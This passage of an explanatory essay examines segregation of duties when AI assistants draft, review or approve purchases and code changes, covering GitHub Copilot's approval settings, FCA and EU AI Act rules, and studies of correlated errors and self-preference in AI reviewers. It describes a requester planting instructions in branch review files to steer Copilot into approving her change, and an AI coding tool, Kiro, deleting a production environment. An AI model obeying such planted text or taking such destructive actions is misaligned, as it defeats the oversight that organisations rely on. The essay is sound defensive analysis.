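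The examples may not settle how closely Ben has to check. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a warning about firms' dependence on the companies that supply their AI. That is a different risk from an approver relying too much on one AI-written paragraph, which can happen even if the firm could easily change suppliers.

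A month later the regulator turned to AI agents, which can carry out transactions as well as write about them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. The firm and its managers should be able to show that they understand the system's autonomy, its risks and the controls those risks require. The FCA's document is official guidance on how to meet the binding duties behind these expectations.

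These expectations apply to human review only indirectly. A firm that lets an AI summary guide Ben's decisions should know what the summary might omit and have a control for it. A human check is one possible control, but a firm can name a responsible senior manager without specifying which documents Ben should open.

When a financial firm's customer uses an agent, Albu adds, the firm should work out what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and consider whether to accept payments on the agent's instructions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate advice for customers, who can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits they set in advance. This differs from a company's approval control because customers are approving what their own agent does with their own money. Even if Ana approved everything her assistant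 did, her company would still need Ben's approval.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, question the use of human review to govern AI and suggest that overall accountability matters more. That is a reasonable response to reviewers who only click "approve", and a manager who will answer for the results has a reason to fix a bad process. But accountability mostly works after the event. The company would know who must answer for the lost $9,000, whereas a working review could have prevented the loss.

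The reviewer's role may change anyway. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a summary by the law firm TLT, reports the review's expectation that people will gradually move from doing tasks themselves to setting limits, granting permissions and overseeing what AI agents produce. Ben would then spend less time on individual purchases and more on deciding which purchases an AI may approve. His mistakes would also matter more, because one badly set limit could let through hundreds of purchases like Ana's.

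### A rule that requires two people to check

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a stricter, binding rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Once the Act's duties for these high-risk systems apply, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to purchasing, and it has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

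The provision requires both people to verify the same AI output, whereas in ordinary segregation of duties, as at Ana's company, one person proposes and the other checks. Checking a face is also more self-contained than checking Ana's claim about compatibility, which requires searching for other products. Two officers can each compare the photographs and reach a view, although poor images and lookalikes can fool them both.

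If the company borrowed this rule for large exceptions, Ben and a buyer in the purchasing department could each look for alternatives before seeing the other's conclusion. Suppose each would find the rival product 60% of the time. If their chances of missing it were independent, at least one of them would find it 84% of the time. If both searched the same catalogue, the figure could stay at 60%. A second verifier helps by looking somewhere else or knowing something different, and the article's wording does not guarantee either.

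The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, narrow the contrast. One of the two verifiers may be the person who operates the system, and automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. An officer who ran the search hoping to find a suspect could therefore be one of the two. If the other officer confirmed the match without looking closely, the log would still contain two names, which is the same weakness as in Ben's approval.

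### What an auditor would ask about Ana's request

An internal auditor who selects Ana's purchase for review a year later can draw a fairly short list of questions from these texts. Most of the records needed to answer them have to exist by the time Ben approves, because nobody can reliably reconstruct later what he saw or how often Ana asked.

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
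| What did the policy require for a purchase without bids? | The version in force that day and any instructions to approvers |
| Could Ben refuse? | The reporting line between him and Ana, and his earlier refusals |
| What did Ben see? | The exact file and any AI summary, with the time he opened each document |
| Is the quotation genuine? | The supplier's original message to the purchasing department |
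| Why did Ana rule out other products? | The alternatives she considered, with the specification that excluded each one |
| What did Ben check for himself? | His notes, searches and calls, including the number he dialled and where he found it |
| Did an AI verdict or summary influence him? | The prompt, sources, settings, model version and full output |
| Did anybody object, or did an AI check fail? | Earlier versions of the request, comments and all results of the company's own checks |
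| Who could change the AI check? | The list of people with that power and the history of changes |

The company doesn't need all of this for a box of printer paper. For a $48,000 exception, its systems could record most of it automatically, and Ben would mainly have to write down what he checked and why it satisfied him. Records of Ana's private sessions with an AI assistant on her phone are the hardest to get, but the auditor can usually do without them if Ben has independent evidence for her important claims.

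The auditor can also look at Ben's decisions as a group. Suppose he has approved all 300 requests he received without questioning any. If one request in 50 contains a serious error, about six of the 300 should have had one, and the chance that none did is 0.2%. The auditor would have good reason to suspect that he isn't reading them. But if AI assistants have cut the error rate to one in 200, the chance that none did rises to 22%. His record is then much weaker evidence that he isn't reading the requests, and the auditor has to examine some of them.

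The best test is to repeat Ben's review. A second person who doesn't know his decision could judge Ana's request using only the file he had, then search for other products. If this person would have refused the request from the file alone, Ben probably didn't perform the control properly, and the company can deal with his workload, training or independence from Ana. If the second person would also have approved it, and finds the $39,000 product only by searching, the control's design is at fault. Reading the file more carefully won't fix that, so the company has to require a market comparison that doesn't come from Ana or her assistant.

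## Whose act it is when an assistant requests or approves

An approval log records accounts, and some of those accounts may now belong to AI assistants. The requirement that requester and approver differ is unclear without an attribution rule, which decides which person, if any, an assistant's act belongs to. If Ana's assistant submits her purchase from its own account and Ana then approves it, the log shows two accounts, but Ana may have been both requester and approver.

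### Three attribution rules

Under the tool rule, everything an assistant does is its user's act, as if the user had typed it. Ana is therefore the requester of anything her assistant submits, and she can't approve it.

Under the separate-identity rule, the assistant is a separate party with its own account and permissions. A system that only compares names will let Ana approve her assistant's request. Simon and Zurko worried about the same loophole when one person had two accounts. Separate accounts are still useful because the log shows which acts were the assistant's, and the company can suspend the assistant without locking Ana out.

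Under the delegate rule, the assistant acts for Ana within set limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which passes part of a user's authority to an agent on stated conditions, from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. Ana might grant her assistant the power to request purchases of up to $5,000, so a request for $48,000 would fall outside the grant. Requests within the limit are Ana's own, so she can't approve them. She also can't authorise the assistant to approve her purchases, because she doesn't have that authority herself.

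| What happens | Tool rule | Separate-identity rule | Delegate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves a request her assistant submitted | Refused | Allowed, unless the company adds an exception | Refused |
| Ana's assistant approves Ana's request | Refused | Allowed, if the assistant may approve purchases | Refused |
| Ben's assistant approves Ana's request | Counts as Ben's approval | Counts as the assistant's approval | Counts as Ben's approval, if the company lets him delegate it |

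The tool rule is good at stopping self-approval, but it can put Ben's name on a purchase he has never seen. The delegate rule handles that case better because the company can let Ben's assistant approve small purchases and require Ben's own approval for large ones.

A company can also combine the rules. It can give each assistant its own account, so that the log is accurate, and record who instructs the assistant. When the system checks that the requester and approver are different people, it treats an assistant's account as belonging to whoever instructs the assistant. Some assistants, such as one that reorders stock every night, have no obvious instructor, so the company has to name a person for them. Attributing too much to Ana usually means that somebody else has to approve a request she could safely have approved, while attributing too little to her lets her approve her own requests.

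### Asking Copilot for a change and then approving it

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts many companies' code, has had to work out these rules in detail. Suppose Ana can edit the code of her company's purchasing system, which requires bids for anything above $10,000. She asks GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, to raise that limit to $50,000. Copilot's cloud agent writes the change and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version. The company requires one approval before anyone can merge a pull request.

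Ana may approve the pull request she asked Copilot to create, but according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval will not count toward the required number and another reviewer must approve it. The rule was slightly stricter when the coding agent was in preview. At that time, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, a person who had assigned a task to Copilot could not approve the result at all.

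GitHub thus gives Copilot a separate identity as the author but adds an exception so that Ana can't exploit it. *ContextNest* has a rule that authors may not publish their own documents. Without a similar exception, Ana could publish a document herself and not break the rule, provided that the system recorded her assistant as the author and she had a reviewer's rights.

Attribution at GitHub also depends on the purpose. When Copilot reviews a change that its cloud agent wrote, GitHub bills the human co-author first, and the organisation only if it can't bill that person. When the agent submits code, GitHub treats it "like an outside contributor" to an open source project, according to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. Automated jobs that test the code, and that may have access to passwords and other secrets, do not start until a person approves them, though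 administrators can remove this step.

GitHub's instructions for that button are written for the person who asked Copilot for the change. So Ana can apparently approve running the tests, but she can't give the approval needed to merge. An auditor who finds "approved by Ana" in a log needs to know which approval it was.

The exception is narrow because GitHub's wording covers someone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, but Ben can also direct Copilot during his review by mentioning it in a comment. If he has it rewrite half the change and then approves the result, he is partly judging his own idea. Ana could also persuade Ben to make the original request to Copilot, which would leave her free to approve the pull request. This resembles Nash and Poland's procedure in which a colleague re-enters Ana's invoice so that she can authorise the payment. Both routes need Ben's involvement, so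 they are less dangerous than self-approval, but the log does not record who decided what the code should do in either case.

### When Copilot's approval counts

Copilot also reviews code. In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, for organisations that enable the policy. This made changes by Copilot's own cloud agent eligible for a full automatic review, where previously they had received only a limited one.

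In September, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number. The feature is a public preview and is off by default. GitHub explains that Copilot otherwise leaves a comment, which neither approves the change nor formally requests changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* sets out who can turn approvals on:

| Level | What administrators can decide |
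|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn them on or off for all repositories, enable them for some, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

With path limits, a company can accept Copilot's approval for documentation, for example, but require a person's approval for the file that contains the bidding limit. If anyone adds code after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval and someone has to request a new review, so Ana can't get a harmless change approved and then add the new limit to it.

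Some teams use the AI reviewer only for advice. *Copilot code review*, a UK Ministry of Justice page for developers, explains that Copilot's comments do not replace the existing approval process. Every Copilot review still includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even when Copilot's approval doesn't count. Ben will see that assessment before he decides, and he may check less carefully because of it.

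The settings also need protection. If the organisation lets repository administrators decide whether to turn on Copilot's approvals, and Ana is one of them, she can turn them on and then benefit from them. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), administrators have also been able to manage review settings through programs since November. The company should therefore restrict and log both its administrators' access and the use of those programs' credentials.

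### Whether Copilot can approve Copilot's work

GitHub's documentation does not make clear whether Copilot's approval can satisfy the rule when Copilot wrote the change. It describes Copilot's approval as satisfying the rule just as a teammate's does, with no exception for Copilot's own pull requests. GitHub also requires "another reviewer" or "someone else" to approve a change that Ana requested from Copilot, but the documentation does not specify whether that reviewer must be a person.

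| Who wrote the change | Who approves it | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, at Ana's request | Ana | No |
| Copilot, at Ana's request | Ben | Yes |
| Ana | Copilot | Only if administrators have enabled it |
| Copilot, at Ana's request | Copilot | The documentation does not settle this |

The rules, read literally, would allow the last case once administrators enable approvals. The reviewing system has its own account name, so comparing accounts may not connect it with the agent that wrote the code. But GitHub may block the combination without mentioning it. A company can find out by trying it in a test repository, and until then it should assume that the approval counts.

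If Copilot's approval does count, Ana could ask Copilot to raise the bidding limit, get its approval and merge the change without anyone else looking at it. Under GitHub's exception, Ana's own approval still wouldn't count, but she would no longer need it. She would be the only person involved even if the AI reviewer were excellent and could judge the agent's code independently.

The simplest fix is to count human approvals separately. If a repository requires n approvals and Copilot may give one of them, only n − 1 people other than Ana have to approve. A company that wants one human reviewer must therefore require two approvals or bar Copilot from approving important files.

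Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a check for GitHub pull requests, uses a policy file that specifies how many people must approve a change to each path and where Anthropic's model Claude may approve. If several rules cover a pull request, the strictest one applies.

### How the requester can influence the reviewer

An AI reviewer can have its own account and still take some of its instructions from the requester. A pull request comes from a branch, a separate copy of the code where someone makes changes before merging them. According to GitHub's documentation, when Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the repository's review instructions from that branch rather than from the main version. This lets developers test new instructions before adopting them.

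It also lets Ana change the instructions for the review of her own change. She could add a line saying that the company has already agreed to all changes to spending limits and that reviewers should focus on spelling. Copilot might ignore such a line, and a person who looked at the pull request would see it, but nobody has to look if Copilot's approval is the only one required. COSO's guidance warns about this conflict, in which the same person can configure an AI system and benefit from its decision.

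Claude Approvals reads its policy file from the repository's default branch, normally the main version, so Ana can't loosen the policy in the same pull request that needs approval. Companies that use Copilot can get some of the same protection by putting important instructions in the organisation's settings and not allowing Copilot to approve changes to instruction files.

Ana can also choose how thorough the review is. Copilot offers a "Lite" review for common problems and a "Balanced" one that uses a stronger model for complex or security-sensitive code. The level she selects when requesting a review overrides the organisation's default. She might choose Lite just because it is cheaper. The pull request shows which level Copilot used, so an auditor could spot a Lite review of a sensitive change.

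Copilot does not review files that list the outside software a program depends on, such as package.json, although a change to one of them could add a malicious or vulnerable package. Administrators should leave those files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

On GitHub, Copilot can't see replies to its review comments, so Ana can't argue with it there as she might with her own assistant. This limits her influence, but she can still edit the code and request another review.

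### Other ways to keep the requester out

A company can go further and not rely on the requester for the facts. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which an AI agent helps a portfolio manager analyse investments and submit trades. The fund's rules limit the carbon intensity of its portfolio, its exposure to high-intensity companies and the size of any one holding.

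When the manager submits a trade through the agent, ordinary software checks it against those limits. The AI model chooses which step to take next, but it doesn't supply the holdings or emissions figures used in the check, and the request can't alter the limits. The software clears the trade if it complies. If the trade breaks a limit and the manager asks for an override, the software holds it until someone else who is authorized to approve overrides releases it.

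Yu and colleagues tested this by trying to override a breach as three different users. The software blocked a portfolio manager who had no right to approve overrides and a submitter who did have that right, but it allowed a compliance officer to proceed. Because it blocked the submitter, the test shows that the software applied the rule to the particular trade and did not just check job titles.

The compliance officer also gets more reliable information than Ben does, because the calculation that reveals the breach doesn't depend on the manager's account. The experiment didn't test whether a compliance officer would judge the override well. The system was a research prototype not connected to a real trading system, so it recorded cleared trades but didn't execute them.

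In *ContextNest*, the ban on publishing one's own document applies only in "governed" mode. In the default "ungoverned" mode, the system approves new documents automatically and AI agents can use them at once. This suits someone working alone. A company can switch modes by changing one line of configuration, but the earlier automatic approvals stay in the record, so an auditor should check which mode was active when a document was approved.

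Another design divides the judgement among specialist agents. In the benchmark *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, three approval agents cover finance, law and procurement. Each has its own memory and credentials, and the servers reject calls without valid credentials. The test cases came from 290 rules extracted from GitLab's company handbook and European data protection law. With the best model tested, the agents responded correctly in 80% of 80 single-stage cases.

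An agent could also fail by citing the wrong rule or not flagging missing information, so the remaining 20% were not all wrong approvals. The models dated from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The results show that separate credentials don't guarantee a correct decision, but they don't show how often a current AI approver would let through a request like Ana's.

Microsoft's guidance for building agents suggests splitting preparation and validation between two agents. One might assemble Ana's purchase file and the other might check it against the policy. The split is useful if the purchasing department controls the validating agent and gives it records that Ana did not choose. If Ana instructs both agents, they count as the same person under the tool rule, and she is still checking her own work.

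Dividing work among agents can hide a problem. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe an unnamed technology company where separate agents handled sales, accounting, purchasing and pay. When a deal closed, the agents posted revenue, bought outside services and raised commissions. Each agent had only the access it needed and passed every access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal.

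The example may be illustrative, since Acciarri and Sullivan, of the consultancy PwC, give no details that would identify the company. But the mechanism is plausible. If each agent counts as a separate party, a check for conflicting permissions finds none, even though nobody has judged the deal as a whole. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving each transaction an identifier that follows it through every system, so that the company can check the agents' combined actions. The identifier should also lead back to the person who started the transaction, because otherwise the company won't know who was barred from approving it.

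### The outage involving Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had been involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a service that customers use to examine their costs was interrupted for 13 hours in part of mainland China.

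The newspaper reported that AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for the change, but in this case they did not.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said misconfigured access controls had given an engineer's role broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. The company said the interruption affected only one service in one region, and it denied the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage at AWS. It also described new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

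The two accounts disagree about the cause but are compatible on what matters for segregation of duties. Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions, as the tool rule describes, and those permissions were enough to delete the environment. The tool rule identifies who is responsible, but nobody else has to judge the action unless the company also requires it.

The tool may have made a difference, even though Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. An engineer who asks for a problem to be fixed may not have deletion in mind, and the tool chooses the method. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to the same goal can require different permissions. If AWS had allowed Kiro to modify the environment but not to delete it, the delegate rule would have stopped this method, even for an engineer with excessive permissions.

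Kiro's request for authorisation wouldn't have supplied the missing second judgement either. The tool asks the engineer who is using it, so the requester is confirming their own request. This is useful because it can catch a misunderstanding between the engineer and the tool, but an engineer who wrongly believes that deletion is safe will confirm it. Mandatory peer review addresses this weakness whichever account of the outage is correct, if the peer looks at what the tool is about to do.

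### Approvals that another agent passes on

When several agents work together, the one that carries out an action may have no direct contact with the approver. Suppose Ana's assistant messages the company's purchasing agent: "Ben has approved the $48,000 order." The purchasing agent can't tell from the message whether Ben approved the order, approved something similar or has never heard of it.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that if another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Claude should also check approvals with serious consequences against other available information, especially when an action is harmful or irreversible. Passing an approval down a chain of agents does not give any of them more authority.

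The purchasing agent should therefore look for Ben's approval in the company's approval system before it buys anything for Ana's order. Zhou and Zhang explain that a message can inform an agent's decision without giving the agent permission to act. The same is true of a statement in a supplier's quotation that the order is already approved.

The assistant doesn't have to lie for a relayed approval to go wrong. Ben might write, "Fine, if no other product works." Ana's assistant could summarise this as "Ben approved", and the condition would disappear. If each agent in a chain preserves such a condition 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it survives four handovers is

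0.95^4 ≈ 0.81

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* offers some indirect evidence that approvals become harder in a chain. In its multi-stage cases, each later approver received a summary of the earlier decisions but still had to judge its own part independently. The best model completed eight of the 20 cases (40%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 80% on single-stage cases, completed 30%. If every case had three stages and the model got each one right 80% of the time, it should have completed about 51%. The summaries may have misled it, but the cases may also have been harder, and with only 20 of them, chance could explain part of the gap.

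An approval can also go out of date. Ben might approve the order on Monday, learn that the workshop will close, and withdraw the approval on Tuesday while the order is still in a queue. If an agent has delegated or postponed an action, the architecture that Yu and colleagues propose therefore checks authority again when the action takes place. It also makes delegated authority expire.

The constitution guides a model's behaviour, but another company's agent may follow different guidance, and any model can make a mistake. It is safer for the software that places the order to verify the approval itself. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials needed to act. The user approves a standard description of the operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. If Ben approved one machine from one supplier for $48,000,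 an agent could not use his approval to buy a $6,000 maintenance contract as well.

For Ana's purchase, the approval record should contain Ben's identity, the exact order, any conditions, the time and an expiry date. The ordering software should read the record directly from the approval system and check that neither Ana nor an assistant acting for her gave the approval. Ana's assistant can tell the purchasing agent that the approval is ready, but no step in the purchase should depend on that message being accurate.

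## When a second AI model counts as independent

The company could have a second AI review Ana's request before Ben sees it. COSO's advice to compare the outputs of independent models is useful only if the company can tell whether two models are independent. The second reviewer needs to catch the improper requests that the first one lets through.

### What two reviewers can share

Ana's assistant and a second reviewer can have up to six things in common, and the company can check each of them separately.

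- **Weights.** These are the numbers a model acquires in training, which govern how it responds to any input. Instances with the same weights have the same gaps in their knowledge.
- **Context.** A reviewer that can read Ana's conversation with her assistant also reads her arguments for the purchase.
- **Instructions.** "Is this justification convincing?" and "Does the policy allow this purchase?" are different questions, and a weak request may pass one and fail the other.
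- **Source of evidence.** The reviewer may know only what is in Ana's file, or it may be able to look up the asset register and rival makers' specifications.
- **Control of settings.** Somebody chooses the model, its instructions and how thorough the review is. On GitHub, the requester can choose the thoroughness.
- **Interests.** An AI reviewer earns no bonus, but the people who run it may have a stake in its answers. If Ana's department runs the reviewer and loses any budget it doesn't spend, it has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

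In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes that the software engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough, because two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, with the same blind spots. Independence therefore has to be measured for each pair of reviewers.

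| Reviewer | Weights | Context | Instructions | Evidence | Settings | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session that wrote the request | Same | Shared | Ana's | Ana's choice | Ana | Ana's |
| A fresh instance of the same model | Same | New | Company can set | Company can set | Company can control | Depends on who runs it |
| Another model from the same developer | Different, but often related | New | Company can set | Company can set | Company can control | Depends on who runs it |
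| Another developer's model | Different | New | Company can set | Company can set | Company can control | Depends on who runs it |
| A fixed rule or database check | None | None | The written rule | The records it reads | Whoever can edit the rule | Depends on who wrote it |

The three middle options differ only in their weights. A company could buy a rival developer's model and let Ana paste in her own file and question. It could also run a fresh instance of her assistant's model with the purchasing department's instructions and direct access to market data. The rival's model shares more with Ana's side because she supplies the file and the question, even though it sounds more independent.

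### The chance that both reviewers miss a request

Suppose that one reviewer misses a share p1 of improper requests and another misses a share p2. If either can stop a request, an improper one gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is

p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term, p1p2, is the chance that both reviewers miss an improper request if their misses are unrelated. The second term adds the effect of correlated errors. φ (phi) is the correlation between two columns, one per reviewer, with a 1 for each improper request the reviewer missed and a 0 for each it caught. This correlation is the columns' covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is that reviewer's miss rate, so multiplying φ by both standard deviations gives the covariance.

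If each reviewer misses 10% of improper requests, both miss 1% of them when φ, the correlation between their misses, is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. If a company handles 10,000 requests a year and 200 are improper, then 2, 11 or 20 improper requests get past both reviewers. One reviewer alone would also miss 20, so the second adds nothing when φ is 1.

φ can be well above zero even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some requests are hard for everyone. Ghanem takes this point from an older theory of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee. They showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs when difficulty varies from one input to the next. Shared weights can add to this, since a flaw that a model tends to write is also one that it may tend to overlook.

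### Whether models favour their own writing

One reason to doubt a same-model reviewer is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. If Ana's assistant wrote her justification and another instance of the same model reviews it, self-preference could make the reviewer more likely to miss an improper request.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. All three preferred their own summaries in side-by-side comparisons. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and the other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, their preference for it grew in proportion.

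Those models are old, but the effect persists in newer ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their sources hidden. To avoid mistaking quality for bias, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

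All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the author of each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so removing the assistant's name from Ana's file would not remove the bias.

A second model from the same developer may not be independent either. Judges in Ansari and colleagues' study ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places too high on average, but that figure includes each judge's own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, reports bias towards related models separately. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model.

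A purchase reviewer, however, decides whether a single request is good enough, which is more like scoring than ranking. Ansari and colleagues also collected scores from 0 to 5, which are less consistent than the rankings. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less, even though it ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. Some of that difference may only reflect how strict each judge is with all answers. The rankings therefore show that self-preference exists, but Ben's company can't use them to estimate how many extra improper requests a same-model reviewer would approve.

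The bias may also be weaker when there is a definite right answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether AI agents had used software tools correctly, and compared its verdicts with those of a program. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, within the range of its errors on four other models (−0.024 to +0.034). *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference in older models that were given a correct answer for comparison. But the judges of text about images favoured themselves with or without reference answers. Still, a reviewer checking Ana's claim against a specification has less room for personal preference than one deciding whether her paragraph is convincing.

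### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A model from another developer won't favor Ana's text as its own writing, but it may still make the same errors as her assistant. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

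Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, but only by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. So replacing a reviewer model with an equally accurate one from another developer may remove only a small part of the overlap in mistakes.

The 60% figure doesn't belong in the formula for joint misses, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while φ depends on how often both are wrong. If reviewers can only approve or refuse, two that are both wrong always give the same answer.

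Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how such similarity affects a judge. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The judge could only compare each answer with the one it would have given, so it passed errors it would have made itself.

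Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models improved. It is unclear whether that still holds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the failures of stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models' programs. But programs that the same model wrote on different attempts kept failing on the same inputs. For purchase requests, this would favour another developer's model over a fresh instance of the same model.

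Two studies measured φ itself. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from or contradicts another. The table applies the formula to their figures, assuming each reviewer misses 10%.

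| Pair of reviewers | φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Kohli's least correlated pair | 0.16 | 2.4% |
| Kohli's average pair | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Begin and colleagues, different models | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Kohli's most correlated pair | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Begin and colleagues, two runs of one model | 0.68 | 7.1% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

Changing the model would thus reduce joint misses from about 7% to 4.6%, still far from the 1% that the company might expect from two independent reviewers. A second run of the same model would still help, reducing misses from 10% to 7.1%. These figures are only a guide for purchasing, because both studies counted every kind of error, whereas the company needs φ for improper requests alone. Kohli's sentences also included many on which people disagree, and the study counted a judge as wrong when it sided with the minority.

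Figures from forecasting look worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But even excellent forecasters all err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so these figures probably overstate how often purchase reviewers would miss the same problems.

Adding more reviewers brings diminishing returns. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of φ carries roughly as much information as

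k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For Kohli's nine, that is about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

The formula for two reviewers also can't predict how often a large panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models in a pool failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems. A calculation from the ordinary correlation between pairs predicted 0.16%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, but a company that relies on a unanimous panel should still measure unanimous errors directly.

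### Fresh sessions and mixed pairs

The studies of correlated errors mostly used questions with short answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a task closer to the review of Ana's file. Song planted 150 errors in 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, ran 900 review sessions, and scored each session on F1, which rewards finding the planted errors and penalises false alarms.

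A fresh Claude session scored 28.6% and the session that had written the material scored 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but the advantage disappeared after Song excluded reviews whose records looked unreliable. Fresh sessions still did better than a second review by the original session, which scored 21.7%.

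A fresh session may help more with Ana's request than with Song's documents. Nobody in Song's experiment was arguing for approval, whereas Ana may have spent half an hour persuading her assistant that the compatibility exception applies, and assistants tend to give way to users who press them. Starting a new session takes little effort and removes that pressure, as long as Ana doesn't write its instructions.

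One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude alone.

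Song's counts for two real reviewers give a φ of about 0.31, a moderate correlation. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found, which left 65 that neither found. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 in common. The correlation mattered less than the individual miss rates, which were 63% for Claude and 57% for GPT-5.4.

The comparison may give Claude too little credit. Song used software to match each complaint to a planted error, partly by shared words, but the error descriptions were in Korean and most of Claude's fresh reviews were in English.

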